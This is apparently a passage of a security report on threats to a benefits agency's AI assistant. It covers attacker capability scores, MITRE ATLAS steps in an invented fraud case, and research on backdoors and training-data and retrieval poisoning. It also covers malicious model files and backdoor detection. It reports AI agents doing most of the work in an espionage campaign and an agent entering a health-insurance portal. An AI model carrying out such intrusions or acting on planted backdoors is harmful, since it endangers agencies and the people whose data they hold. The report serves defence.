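| Deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
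| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

By these estimates, even an amateur has about a 50 percent chance of succeeding with a deceptive message or an attack on an unpatched server. The score for bribery rises from 1 to 4 between OC2 and OC3. Side channels score at the bottom of the scale until the attacker is a state, but they were among the vectors the experts disagreed on most.

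An agency can't read its own risk straight off the table. The imagined victim is an average technology company with only basic security. An attempt counts as successful if it directly helps the thief towards the weights, even if several more steps remain. The scores also describe one operation, and an agency may face many. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

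With p = 0.2 and ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 89%. Attempts against the same defence are rarely independent, so the true figure would usually be lower, but an agency that attracts many attackers still can't safely ignore a vector with a score of 1.

The list also has gaps for a government cloud. None of the 38 vectors is specifically an attack from a neighbouring tenant. RAND left out poisoned training data, as well as prompt injection that doesn't run code, because neither is a likely step in stealing weights, so the claimant's letter has no score at any level.

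The scores are structured expert judgement, which is weaker evidence than a count of attacks and their outcomes. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 who worked at leading AI companies and six government information security specialists. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the result as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. RAND overrode experts who called an attack infeasible when known cases contradicted them. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the state-level attackers.

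RAND gives good reasons to think the estimates may be too low. Several of its national-security interviewees said that most state operations they knew of had never become public. States also reuse tools they have already paid for, so the cost of building an attack from scratch overstates the cost of the next one. However, outsiders cannot check the interviewees' claim, and the secrecy that hides successful attacks presumably hides failures too.

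The follow-up suggests that such scores depend heavily on how the exercise is designed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked twenty experts, ten at a workshop in May 2025 and ten separately, to judge 44 vectors for stealing know-how. The experts considered exposed credentials, misconfigurations, former employees, social engineering and software supply-chain attacks feasible even for amateurs (OC1). In 2024, RAND had given amateurs the lowest score for compromising code that an organisation builds into its software. Amateurs may have improved, but the difference does not establish a trend, because the second study covered a different asset and converted experts' yes-or-no ratings to a five-point scale.

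### What the attacker knows about the model

An adversary with ample funding may still know little about the model. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning distinguishes white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the model, from black-box attackers, who can only send it queries and study the answers. Gray-box attackers fall between the two. MITRE's *Full AI Model Access* defines white-box access as complete knowledge of the architecture, the parameters and the categories the model uses. An attacker with this access can copy the model and practise attacks offline, where the defender is unlikely to notice. *Security-First AI* (2025) describes partial knowledge as more realistic, because published code or shared benchmarks often reveal something about a system.

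The agency's choice of model affects which kind of attacker it faces. If it runs open weights, anyone can download the original, and only the adapter and system prompt remain secret. A closed model hides its weights, but this gives limited protection because many systems rely on the same hosted models and so share their weaknesses, as MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* points out. An attacker can open an ordinary account with the vendor, find a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, and then try it on the agency's application. MITRE's *AI Model Access* also covers indirect access, both by people, such as the claimant, who reach a model only through a product that uses it, and by people who can get at the physical environment where its data is collected.

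Much of the research assumes attackers who know more than this. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared the assumptions behind the six most-studied attacks with the answers of 271 industrial practitioners about how they use AI. All six threat models applied to some real use, but researchers were often "too generous with the attacker", assuming access to information that real deployments do not often expose. They also tended to study a model alone, although in practice it is part of a longer pipeline. An agency should therefore check what access and knowledge the researchers assumed the attacker had before using a reported success rate in a threat model.

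There is a case for testing a model against an attacker who has its weights. Cryptographers have long designed systems to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key, because design secrets tend to leak, and the same logic applies to models. The survey also covered industry, and its answers date from 2023 or earlier. An agency that fine-tunes a public model today has already given outsiders most of the information that Grosse and colleagues found scarce. Their criticism probably still holds for training data and adapters, which an agency can keep to itself, but it is weaker for the underlying model. It is sensible to use white-box results as a worst case and to estimate separately how an adversary would obtain the knowledge.

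### The course of an attack in MITRE ATLAS

The five properties describe an adversary at the start of an attack. To follow what happens next, defenders often use ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It has the same structure as ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary computer networks. Each column is a tactic, meaning a goal of the attacker, with techniques for achieving it listed underneath. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a training company, counts 16 tactics in the May 2026 release, of which 14 come from ATT&CK and two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to ATLAS.

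The table applies all sixteen to an invented case in which a fraud ring wants the benefits office's assistant to overstate illnesses. In this case, the assistant runs on an open-weight model with an adapter.

| Tactic | Attacker's aim | The fraud ring's step |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn about the target | Reads contract notices that name the base model |
| Resource Development | Obtain tools and infrastructure | Downloads the same base model and rents a GPU |
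| Initial Access | Get a foothold | Tricks a contractor's developer into revealing a password |
| AI Model Access | Reach the model at some level | Sends test prompts from the developer's account |
| Execution | Run malicious code | Runs a script in the developer's workspace |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold | Creates a second access key |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain more rights | Takes on a role with too many permissions |
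| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection | Works only during the developer's usual hours |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and secrets | Finds a storage key in a notebook |
| Discovery | Map the AI environment | Finds the adapter in the model registry |
| Collection | Gather files of interest | Puts the adapter and some test cases in one folder |
| AI Attack Staging | Prepare the attack on the model | Runs the adapter offline and tries wordings until a summary comes out wrong |
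| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems | Directs the script from a rented server |
| Exfiltration | Take the model or data out | Downloads the folder |
| Lateral Movement | Move through the network towards the AI system | Crosses from the contractor's workspace to the office's registry |
| Impact | Manipulate, degrade or misuse the system | Submits letters containing the wordings that worked |

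The attack's steps have an order that the columns do not show. The ring must get into the office's registry to find the adapter, and must download the adapter before it can rehearse offline. It begins as an external adversary and gains an insider's access when it gets the password. The office has many chances to notice the intrusion up to the download, but afterwards it sees only letters from claimants.

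Attackers don't need every ATLAS tactic. CyberDefenders describe a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's own red team attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team queried the model until it could train a working copy, looked for inputs that the copy got wrong, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. In ATLAS's terms, the attack moved from AI Model Access to AI Attack Staging to Impact. By this account, the team did not touch the code. Monitoring designed only to detect intruders would have shown a customer sending many queries.

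The May release of ATLAS has 57 case studies. Kressel and colleagues describe ATLAS as resting partly on demonstrations by red teams and researchers, although CyberDefenders call the case studies real attacks on real systems. The Microsoft exercise is one such demonstration. An agency therefore can't use the number of case studies to estimate how often criminals or states attack AI. For comparison, ATT&CK listed 182 hostile groups and 61 campaigns in its October release, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). ATLAS now has a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026). An agency with limited time can start with the mature ones. Because MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly, the threat model should record which release it is based on.

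### Whether AI is making the capability scale outdated

RAND's scale measures an operation by its people, skill and money, and AI agents are changing how much of each an attack requires. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, revisits hacking exercises from an earlier study. In these capture-the-flag challenges, participants break into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. People in the earlier study had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. They almost never solved the harder challenges, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference.

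The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running models that were publicly available in April 2026. It solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The operator's prompts showed no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the operator intervened only when a process hung. RAND defines an OC1 attacker as having several days and $1,000, so an amateur now has more than enough time and money to complete tasks that people with some security training failed.

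The result is narrower than it sounds because the systems were vulnerable by design and nobody was defending them. In at least one case, an AI model saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had left behind. That run shows how an agent might exploit a half-repaired system, but it is a weaker test of what the second model could do alone. Sperisen and colleagues argue that such tests now need active defenders. In support, they cite the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, suggested that simulated networks without defenders might also soon become too easy to reveal differences between models.

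Evidence from real campaigns supports this, though most of it comes from AI companies. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including government agencies, and broke into a small number. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people made a few of the decisions. Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work, so the operators still had to check its results. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that outsiders would need to confirm the account. If the account is right, the immediate effect is that a state needs fewer specialists for each operation, so it can run more of them and attack targets it previously considered not worth the effort.

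*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, Anthropic, 2026) maps a year of attacks that used AI onto ATT&CK. It concludes that the patterns challenge judging an actor's risk by its technical sophistication or the range of techniques it uses. This is a problem for any scale that ranks adversaries by skill. The sample consists of attacks that Anthropic investigated, so it may miss actors who use other companies' models or run their own.

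AI agents undermine RAND's scores more than its levels. The level definitions compare an operation with what a certain number of people could do, so an amateur with a good agent can count as OC2 or higher for some tasks. The assumption about who belongs at which level is now dated. RAND marked social engineering, password cracking and all five of its AI-specific vectors as liable to change very quickly. An agency using the 2024 table would be prudent to score amateurs at least one level higher for unpatched software and exposed credentials. It has less reason to do so for bribery, break-ins or intercepting communications, where an agent cannot easily replace people, legal cover or years of preparation.

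The scale is harder to apply to an attack that may have no human attacker. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agency that runs such a portal can classify the agent's position as external and test its capability, but the agent's goal is harder to determine. If a person sent it, the threat model can describe that person. If the agent went there while pursuing some other task, nobody weighed the value of the records against the cost or the risk of getting caught. RAND's scores are based on the assumption that somebody does. Such an agent might therefore try a portal that criminals would not consider worth attacking.

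## Attacks on training and reference data

An attacker can change how an AI system behaves by altering the data it learns from or the documents it looks up, without modifying the model directly. The benefits office has both kinds of data, in its past cases for fine-tuning and its assistant's search index.

### Where adversaries reach the data

Suppose the office wants a model that spots incomplete medical evidence. It exports past letters from the case files, and a contractor labels each one complete or incomplete. Engineers remove duplicates and unreadable scans, store the rest in the office's cloud account and start a training job. Every few months they add new letters and caseworkers' corrections, then retrain the model.

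| Step | Who can read the data | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Insiders at intake | External adversaries, by submitting documents; supply-chain adversaries, through bought or public data |
| Labelling | Labellers, who count as insiders; supply-chain adversaries who have broken into the contractor | Both, by changing labels or dropping records |
| Cleaning | Insiders who run the scripts | Those insiders; supply-chain adversaries, through the cleaning software |
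| Storage | Administrators at the agency and cloud provider; cross-tenant adversaries if separation fails | Anyone among them with permission to write |
| Training | Insiders who run the job; cross-tenant adversaries if GPU memory leaks | Insiders who choose which files the job uses |
| Retraining | Insiders who review new cases | External adversaries, through new letters; insiders, through false corrections |

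A claimant cannot open the training folder, but any letter he sends may end up in it. The office may also buy data. Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, point out in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) that collecting and labelling enough data costs more than most organisations can manage, so these organisations rely on public or commercial datasets and inherit the risks.

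The main official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with two other American agencies and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's announcement of 22 May, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), recommends it to federal agencies, owners of national security systems and others. Under the guidance, organisations should repeat their checks whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. For the office, that means treating a caseworker's correction as carefully as the original training data.

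### Poisoning as an optimisation problem

Someone who poisons training data is solving a constrained optimisation problem. The attacker picks a small set of records, P, to add or alter, and the office unknowingly trains on them along with its clean data, D:

choose P to maximise S(θ_P)

subject to |P| ≤ k and A(θ_P) ≥ A(θ_clean) − δ

Here θ_P is the weights that training on D and P produces, and θ_clean is the weights that training on D alone would have produced. S is the share of chosen inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. A is accuracy on ordinary inputs, k is the number of records the attacker can control, and δ is a loss of accuracy small enough for testers to overlook.

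The attacker cannot set the weights directly, and would have to run the training to learn exactly how well a given P works. An outsider who doesn't know the office's data or settings has to guess, perhaps after testing on a similar public model. But simple methods can work well enough that the need to guess protects the office less than one might hope.

Availability poisoning aims to make the model worse in general. Targeted poisoning aims to cause errors on particular inputs, such as letters from one clinic. A backdoor causes errors only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase in the letterhead. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), issued with agencies from seven other countries, defines all three for models, and the terms also apply to data. The attacker may not need to write any text. Smith and Ingram note that researchers have planted triggers purely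 by switching labels, which a dishonest labeller could do.

Ordinary testing should reveal availability poisoning, since overall accuracy falls. It reveals a targeted attack only if the test set includes enough letters from the targeted clinic. A backdoor stays hidden unless a test input happens to contain the trigger, which the office doesn't know.

### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

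Earlier work on poisoning a language model's original training, or pretraining, assumed that the attacker controls some percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in a joint experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

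The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (fragments of words) per parameter, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, and ran every setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

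An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output, a measure of how hard the text is to predict, by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at all four model sizes, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The benefits office does not pretrain models, so the fine-tuning results matter more to it. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

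The figure of 250 applies to one behaviour, writing gibberish, which is probably among the easiest to teach. The researchers did not check whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. No model tested had more than 13 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the result holds for the largest commercial models.

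### What the 2026 experiments add

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining data survives later training. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent issue a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest agent issued this command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters.

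This attack needed far more than 250 documents. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poisoned data, with one training run for each amount. The success rate was 20.0% when 0.1% of the data was poisoned, or about 500,000 documents. It fell to 0.8% with about 50,000 documents and was 1.4% with 2,500, a slight rise that the researchers attribute to noise. Every run used the same total amount of data, so the experiment cannot show whether success depended on the number of poisoned documents or their percentage of the data.

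The effect of model size also differs between attacks. The file-path backdoor grew stronger with size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) instead taught models to prefer one company over its rival. Clean fine-tuning cut the shift in preference from 19.0 percentage points to 2.6 in their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, but only from 18.6 to 7.4 in their smallest. A mild preference may be easier for later training to overwrite than a response to a specific trigger.

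Graf and colleagues also estimated how much text planted in web comments reaches a training set at all. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they simulated, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who tried pages at random would therefore have to try about 190,000 to place 250 documents. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments, and an attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 successful posts. The true number could be higher because the researchers simulated the comments, so they did not face the spam protection on real sites. They also tested only one set of filters.

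### Fixed counts and fixed percentages

The type of attacker to expect depends on whether poisoning requires a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. A 13-billion-parameter model in the 2025 experiment trained on 260 billion tokens. If an attack needed 0.1% of them, the attacker would have to place 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length used there. That suggests a well-organised operation or someone who controls a data source. If 250 documents are enough, a patient amateur is a plausible adversary.

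The assumptions also affect how well spot checks work. If a reviewer reads *m* records at random from a set of *N* that contains *k* poisoned ones, then

P(reviewer sees at least one) ≈ 1 − (1 − k/N)ᵐ

Suppose the reviewer reads 500 records and recognises every poisoned one she sees. If the attack needs 1% of the data, she has a better than 99% chance of finding some, however large the set. If it needs 250 records, her chance is about 71% in a set of 100,000 and about 1% in a set of ten million. An agency that fine-tunes on a few thousand letters can therefore get real protection from reading them. The developer of the original model has too much training data for this to work, and anyone who downloads that model is exposed to whatever poisoning the developer missed.

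Percentages still matter for some attacks. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied the general loss of quality that an availability attacker wants and found that it roughly follows a power law:

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned fraction of the data, Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and C and a are fitted constants. The law implies that a fixed number of poisoned documents does less harm in a larger dataset, although the constants vary with model size and training length.

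*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a covert attack that also depends on the percentage of training examples that are poisoned. The attack makes a model favour a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, by training it on answers that never mention that subject. When 40% of the examples were poisoned, a set of 5,000 worked as well as a set of 10,000. Few claimants could supply 40% of a training set, but a company that sells fine-tuning data could.

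Clean data can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 clean lists written for other users. The resulting model answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. The researchers suggest that the clean lists keep the model from associating German with the task, so it associates German with the name instead.

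### Poisoning a retrieval index

An attacker can poison a search index without training the model. The office's software adds to the prompt only the few passages whose embeddings lie closest to the caseworker's question, so a planted passage must rank among them and then lead the model to the wrong answer. It can do harm as soon as the software indexes it. The office can undo the damage by deleting the passage, whereas a poisoned model may need retraining.

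*CamoDocs* (2026) tested an attack of this kind on a collection of 5,233,329 documents. The 1,000 planted documents, ten for each of 100 questions, made up about 0.019% of the collection. Before any defence was applied, the system retrieved more than 92% of them. The size of the collection gave little protection because a planted document has to outrank only other documents on the same subject. Retrieval does not guarantee a wrong answer, but the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that an earlier attack succeeded over 90% of the time with five documents per question.

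A small index of shared rules can be even easier to poison. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), a single planted rule made up 1.6% of the collection and was retrieved for about 85% of test prompts. A false entry in the office's index of benefit rules could affect almost every case, whereas a false letter affects only one if the software searches only the current claimant's file. Far fewer people should therefore have permission to add to the index than to a claimant's file.

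### Theft of pooled data and exposure at contractors

Stealing the raw data takes less skill than poisoning it and may do more harm. Training is easiest to run when the data is in one place, so the office copies letters into a single folder, even though its case system keeps them behind separate permissions. Anyone with the key to that folder can download thousands of medical histories. A thief gets far more this way than by querying the trained model in the hope that it repeats some of them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that pooling data like this attracts attackers, and attributes several high-profile leaks in 2025 to compromised third-party services, without naming them.

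The labelling contractor is one such third party. Labellers must read a letter to judge it, so encryption in storage and transit does not hide it from them. They may work on their own computers, possibly abroad, and the contractor may keep copies after the project ends. Souly and colleagues say that adversaries could infiltrate contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but add that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of attacks through the public web.

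The office can reduce both risks by having labellers work inside its own cloud account, with downloads disabled. It can also mask the data first, and NSA recommends replacing sensitive details with realistic but false ones. But even without a name or claim number, a medical letter may identify someone if it mentions a rare disease and the name of a small town.

### What checks on the data can establish

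A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a different code, so an agency that records the hash when data arrive can later tell whether anyone has changed them. This check can't detect data that were poisoned before they arrived, because the recorded hash was computed from the poisoned file.

NSA guidance describes two poisoning attacks, only one of which a hash can detect. Some large datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys an expired domain on such a list and replaces its content. The guidance puts the cost at roughly $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. A hash of the original content, recorded when the curator made the list, exposes the swap. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot. The curator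 then hashes the poisoned version, so everyone who downloads it sees a valid match.

Provenance records show who supplied each item and who changed it. NSA recommends keeping them in a signed ledger that allows additions but no edits, and stopping a training run if the database fails its certificate check. After an incident, the office can use the ledger to find every model trained on a bad batch. The office could also cap the number of examples from any one clinic or labeller, which makes it harder for a single source to supply a fixed number of poisoned examples. But provenance cannot establish that a source is honest, because a claimant's false letter can still have an accurate provenance record.

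The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends quarantining outside data on an isolated system until they pass inspection, with automated scans for malicious content and poisoning. This is a sensible barrier against malware and crude tampering, but the German-language experiment shows that a batch can pass a trial on its own and still create a backdoor when mixed with the office's data. A better trial would compare a model trained on the mixture with one trained on the office's data alone. The comparison could still miss a backdoor if nobody tests its trigger, since poisoning may not lower scores on general benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5% on such benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean model.

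Statistical filters remove records that look unusual. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences on the data, some of them unrealistically strong. In one, they told a language model exactly how the attack worked and asked it to remove suspicious examples. In another, a model paraphrased every answer. None consistently stopped the attack, although some do stop more conventional poisoning. The main datasets were entirely poisoned, so the result applies more to a dishonest supplier than to a few planted letters.

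Filters also produce false alarms. A detector for poisoned search results in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) caught 88.13% of poisoned cases and wrongly flagged 13.16% of clean ones. If one case in 1,000 were poisoned, staff would investigate about 150 false alarms for each poisoned case the detector caught.

These experiments all came after the May 2025 guidance, and some of it needs updating. NSA suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples. This is reasonable against availability poisoning, but a hundredfold increase in clean examples did little against the fine-tuning backdoor of 2025, and Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can make matters worse. The guidance also treats abrupt changes in a model's performance as a likely sign of attack and gradual ones as natural drift, but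 a backdoor causes neither until someone uses the trigger.

Since checks on the data cannot rule out a backdoor, the office should also limit what a poisoned model could do. Hu and colleagues recommend giving agents few permissions and screening their commands before they run. The office's assistant only writes summaries, so it does not need to be able to run commands. The caseworker can also read the original letter before deciding a claim.

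## Supply-chain attacks on models, software and hardware

A supply-chain attack reaches the benefits office through something an outsider made, such as the model it downloads or the software and chips that run the model. Checks on the office's own letters do not protect it from faults in these components.

### What the agency imports and who vouches for it

Suppose the office runs an open-weight model on rented GPUs and adds an adapter from a contractor. The table lists what must be in place before the system handles its first claim. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs. An accelerator is a chip, such as a GPU, designed for calculations like those in AI. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a device.

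| Import | Who usually vouches for it | What they can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | Model developer | Which file it released |
| Adapter | Contractor, or an individual with an account on a public site | Which original model and examples they used |
| Libraries | Volunteer or company maintainers; the index that distributes the package | Which project account published the release |
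| Container | Publisher of the container image | What it packed, and when |
| Build tools | Supplier of the build service; agency for its own settings | Which steps ran to produce the software |
| Accelerators | Chip maker; cloud provider that bought and installed them | Model, origin and installation |
| Firmware and drivers | Chip maker; cloud provider that chooses the version | That the maker released this version |
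| Outside services | Operator, through its contract and assessments | How it handles the agency's data and its own suppliers |

Most of these assurances concern where something came from and provide little evidence of how it will behave. Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, can identify the account that uploaded a file and scan the file for malicious code, but it does not retrain the model to check the developer's description. Adapters are small and cheap to make, so many people publish them. They deserve particular care because an adapter can change any answer the model gives.

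### Two ways a model file can be hostile

Software saves a model by serialising it, or converting it from objects in memory into a file. Pickle, an old and common format in the Python programming language, stores instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. Loading a pickle file therefore means running somebody else's code. If an attacker has added instructions, the office's server runs them with its own permissions before the model answers any questions. The added instructions might copy the storage keys or open a connection to the attacker.

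Safer formats remove this ability. A safetensors file, for example, contains a list of names and dimensions followed by the numbers, so the loading software has nothing to execute. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends such formats, or settings that load only the weights, and finds that they rarely have significant downsides. But they protect only the loading of that file. A model often comes with scripts that install it or prepare its input, and malicious code in those scripts can do the same damage. Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights, where antivirus software may not scan. A safe loader does not run those pieces, but another malicious program on the server could reassemble them.

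A backdoor needs no added code because it lies in the values of the weights, which a safe loader copies unchanged. Converting a hostile pickle file to safetensors on an isolated machine would therefore remove the attacker's code but keep the backdoor.

Attackers can also produce such weights without poisoning the original training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government research programme, considers an attacker who downloads a public model, fine-tunes it to respond to a trigger and uploads it again under a similar name. It also describes experiments in which researchers planted backdoors in models of 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters by editing the weights directly, using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. The triggers often worked nearly every time, with a negligible loss of ordinary performance.

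### How hostile files have reached users

In February 2025, the software security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models it had found on Hugging Face. The models were pickle files packed in an unusual type of archive, and the site's scanner did not flag them. Python carries out a pickle file's instructions in order, so the malicious code at the start of each file ran before the loader reached a fault further on and stopped. The code connected to an outside address and gave whoever controlled that address remote access to the machine. ReversingLabs thought the files looked more like a test of the method than an active campaign. Hugging Face removed them within a day of the report. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites 2025 research in which malicious model files continued to get past the security checks of popular sharing sites.

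Attackers can also compromise the process that builds a library. In December 2024 they did this to Ultralytics, a widely used package for image-recognition models. According to the Python Package Index, which distributes the package, the attackers exploited a weakness in the project's automated build process on GitHub to plant files in its build cache. The project's release process then used those files and published packages that installed cryptocurrency-mining software on users' machines. Reading the public source code would not have revealed the miner. The attackers later published two more malicious versions using an old access token that the project had not revoked.

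There is much less evidence of backdoored weights. Reese and colleagues report no hidden triggers "in the wild", and their programme found no coordinated attack when it ran its detectors on models from public repositories. These findings suggest that an agency should deal with executable files first, particularly as safe formats are so easy to adopt. They are weaker evidence that backdoors are rare, because they depend partly on how well the detectors work.

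### What TrojAI found about detecting backdoors

TrojAI was a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. The programme focused on finished models because buyers, like the benefits office, often have little or no access to the training data.

NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them with backdoors, which the programme called trojans. The largest had 9 billion parameters. In each round, NIST published some models for the research teams to practise on and kept others secret. Each team submitted its detector as a container, which NIST ran on its own machines without internet access. The detector examined a model and returned the probability that it contained a backdoor. Teams could not inspect the secret models by hand or adjust their software during the test.

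The main measure of accuracy was eventually the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC:

AUC = P(score of a random backdoored model > score of a random clean model)

Ties count as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

The two dominant methods were weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model, and trigger inversion, which searches for an input, or in some cases an output, that would reveal a backdoor. For trigger inversion, the table gives the range of the best scores from each round. For weight analysis, it gives one team's scores. The columns often come from different rounds, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

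| Model type | Trigger inversion, AUC | Weight analysis, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.86–0.93 | Not listed |
| Object detection | 0.93–0.96 | 0.75 |
| Smaller text models | 0.92–0.95 | 0.95 |
| Reinforcement learning (agents trained by reward) | 1.00 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Malware and network security | 0.71–0.99 | 0.72–0.99 |
| Large language models | 1.00 | Not listed |

The perfect score for large language models comes from a very small test. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the test set had 12 models, all based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and that six of them were backdoored. A detector that catches 61% of backdoored models would catch all six about one time in twenty, since 0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05. A later round tested 136 language models, but it does not appear in the final report's list of successful results for trigger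 inversion.

The backdoors in the small test were also convenient for detectors because each trigger made the model produce a fixed piece of text. The winning detector, BAIT, tried different opening words and checked whether the model continued with unusual certainty. That certainty might well be missing if a backdoor made the office's assistant overstate illnesses in different words each time.

Reese and colleagues then took the four detectors that had scored perfectly and tested them on 12 other language models, whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. An attacker who can submit several letters may not mind if the trigger sometimes fails. Trigger reliability mattered much less in an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, where weaker triggers lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05.

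Many detectors also performed poorly on models unlike those they were trained on. Some that did well in one image-classification round did badly in the next. Changes in training settings, such as the learning rate, could also make them less accurate. False alarms persisted because clean models learn misleading shortcuts that can look like backdoors. Weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, and the programme did not test the largest commercial models.

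When a contractor fine-tunes a known public model, an analyst can subtract the original weights from the adapted ones and look for odd changes. Reese and colleagues found this significantly easier than examining a model trained from scratch. An agency should therefore ask its contractor for the exact version of the original model as well as the adapted weights. The comparison does not show that the original was clean.

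Finding a backdoor still leaves the problem of removing it. TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's result. A repair that halves this rate without reducing accuracy scores 0.5. The best entry shown for language models, from December 2024, scored about 0.52. Replacing a suspect model is therefore safer than repairing it, if the office has a trustworthy copy to go back to.

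The results justify scanning imported models, provided that nobody treats a clean scan as proof that a model is safe. Reese and colleagues recommend combining provenance checks, filters on a running model and continuous monitoring, and they describe large language models as an unsolved security problem.

### What signatures and bills of materials establish

Some checks concern a model's history instead of its weights. A developer signs a model by hashing its file and encoding the result in a signature made with a private key, which the agency checks with the matching public key. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) also covers things such as training data sources and a model's known limitations.

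| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
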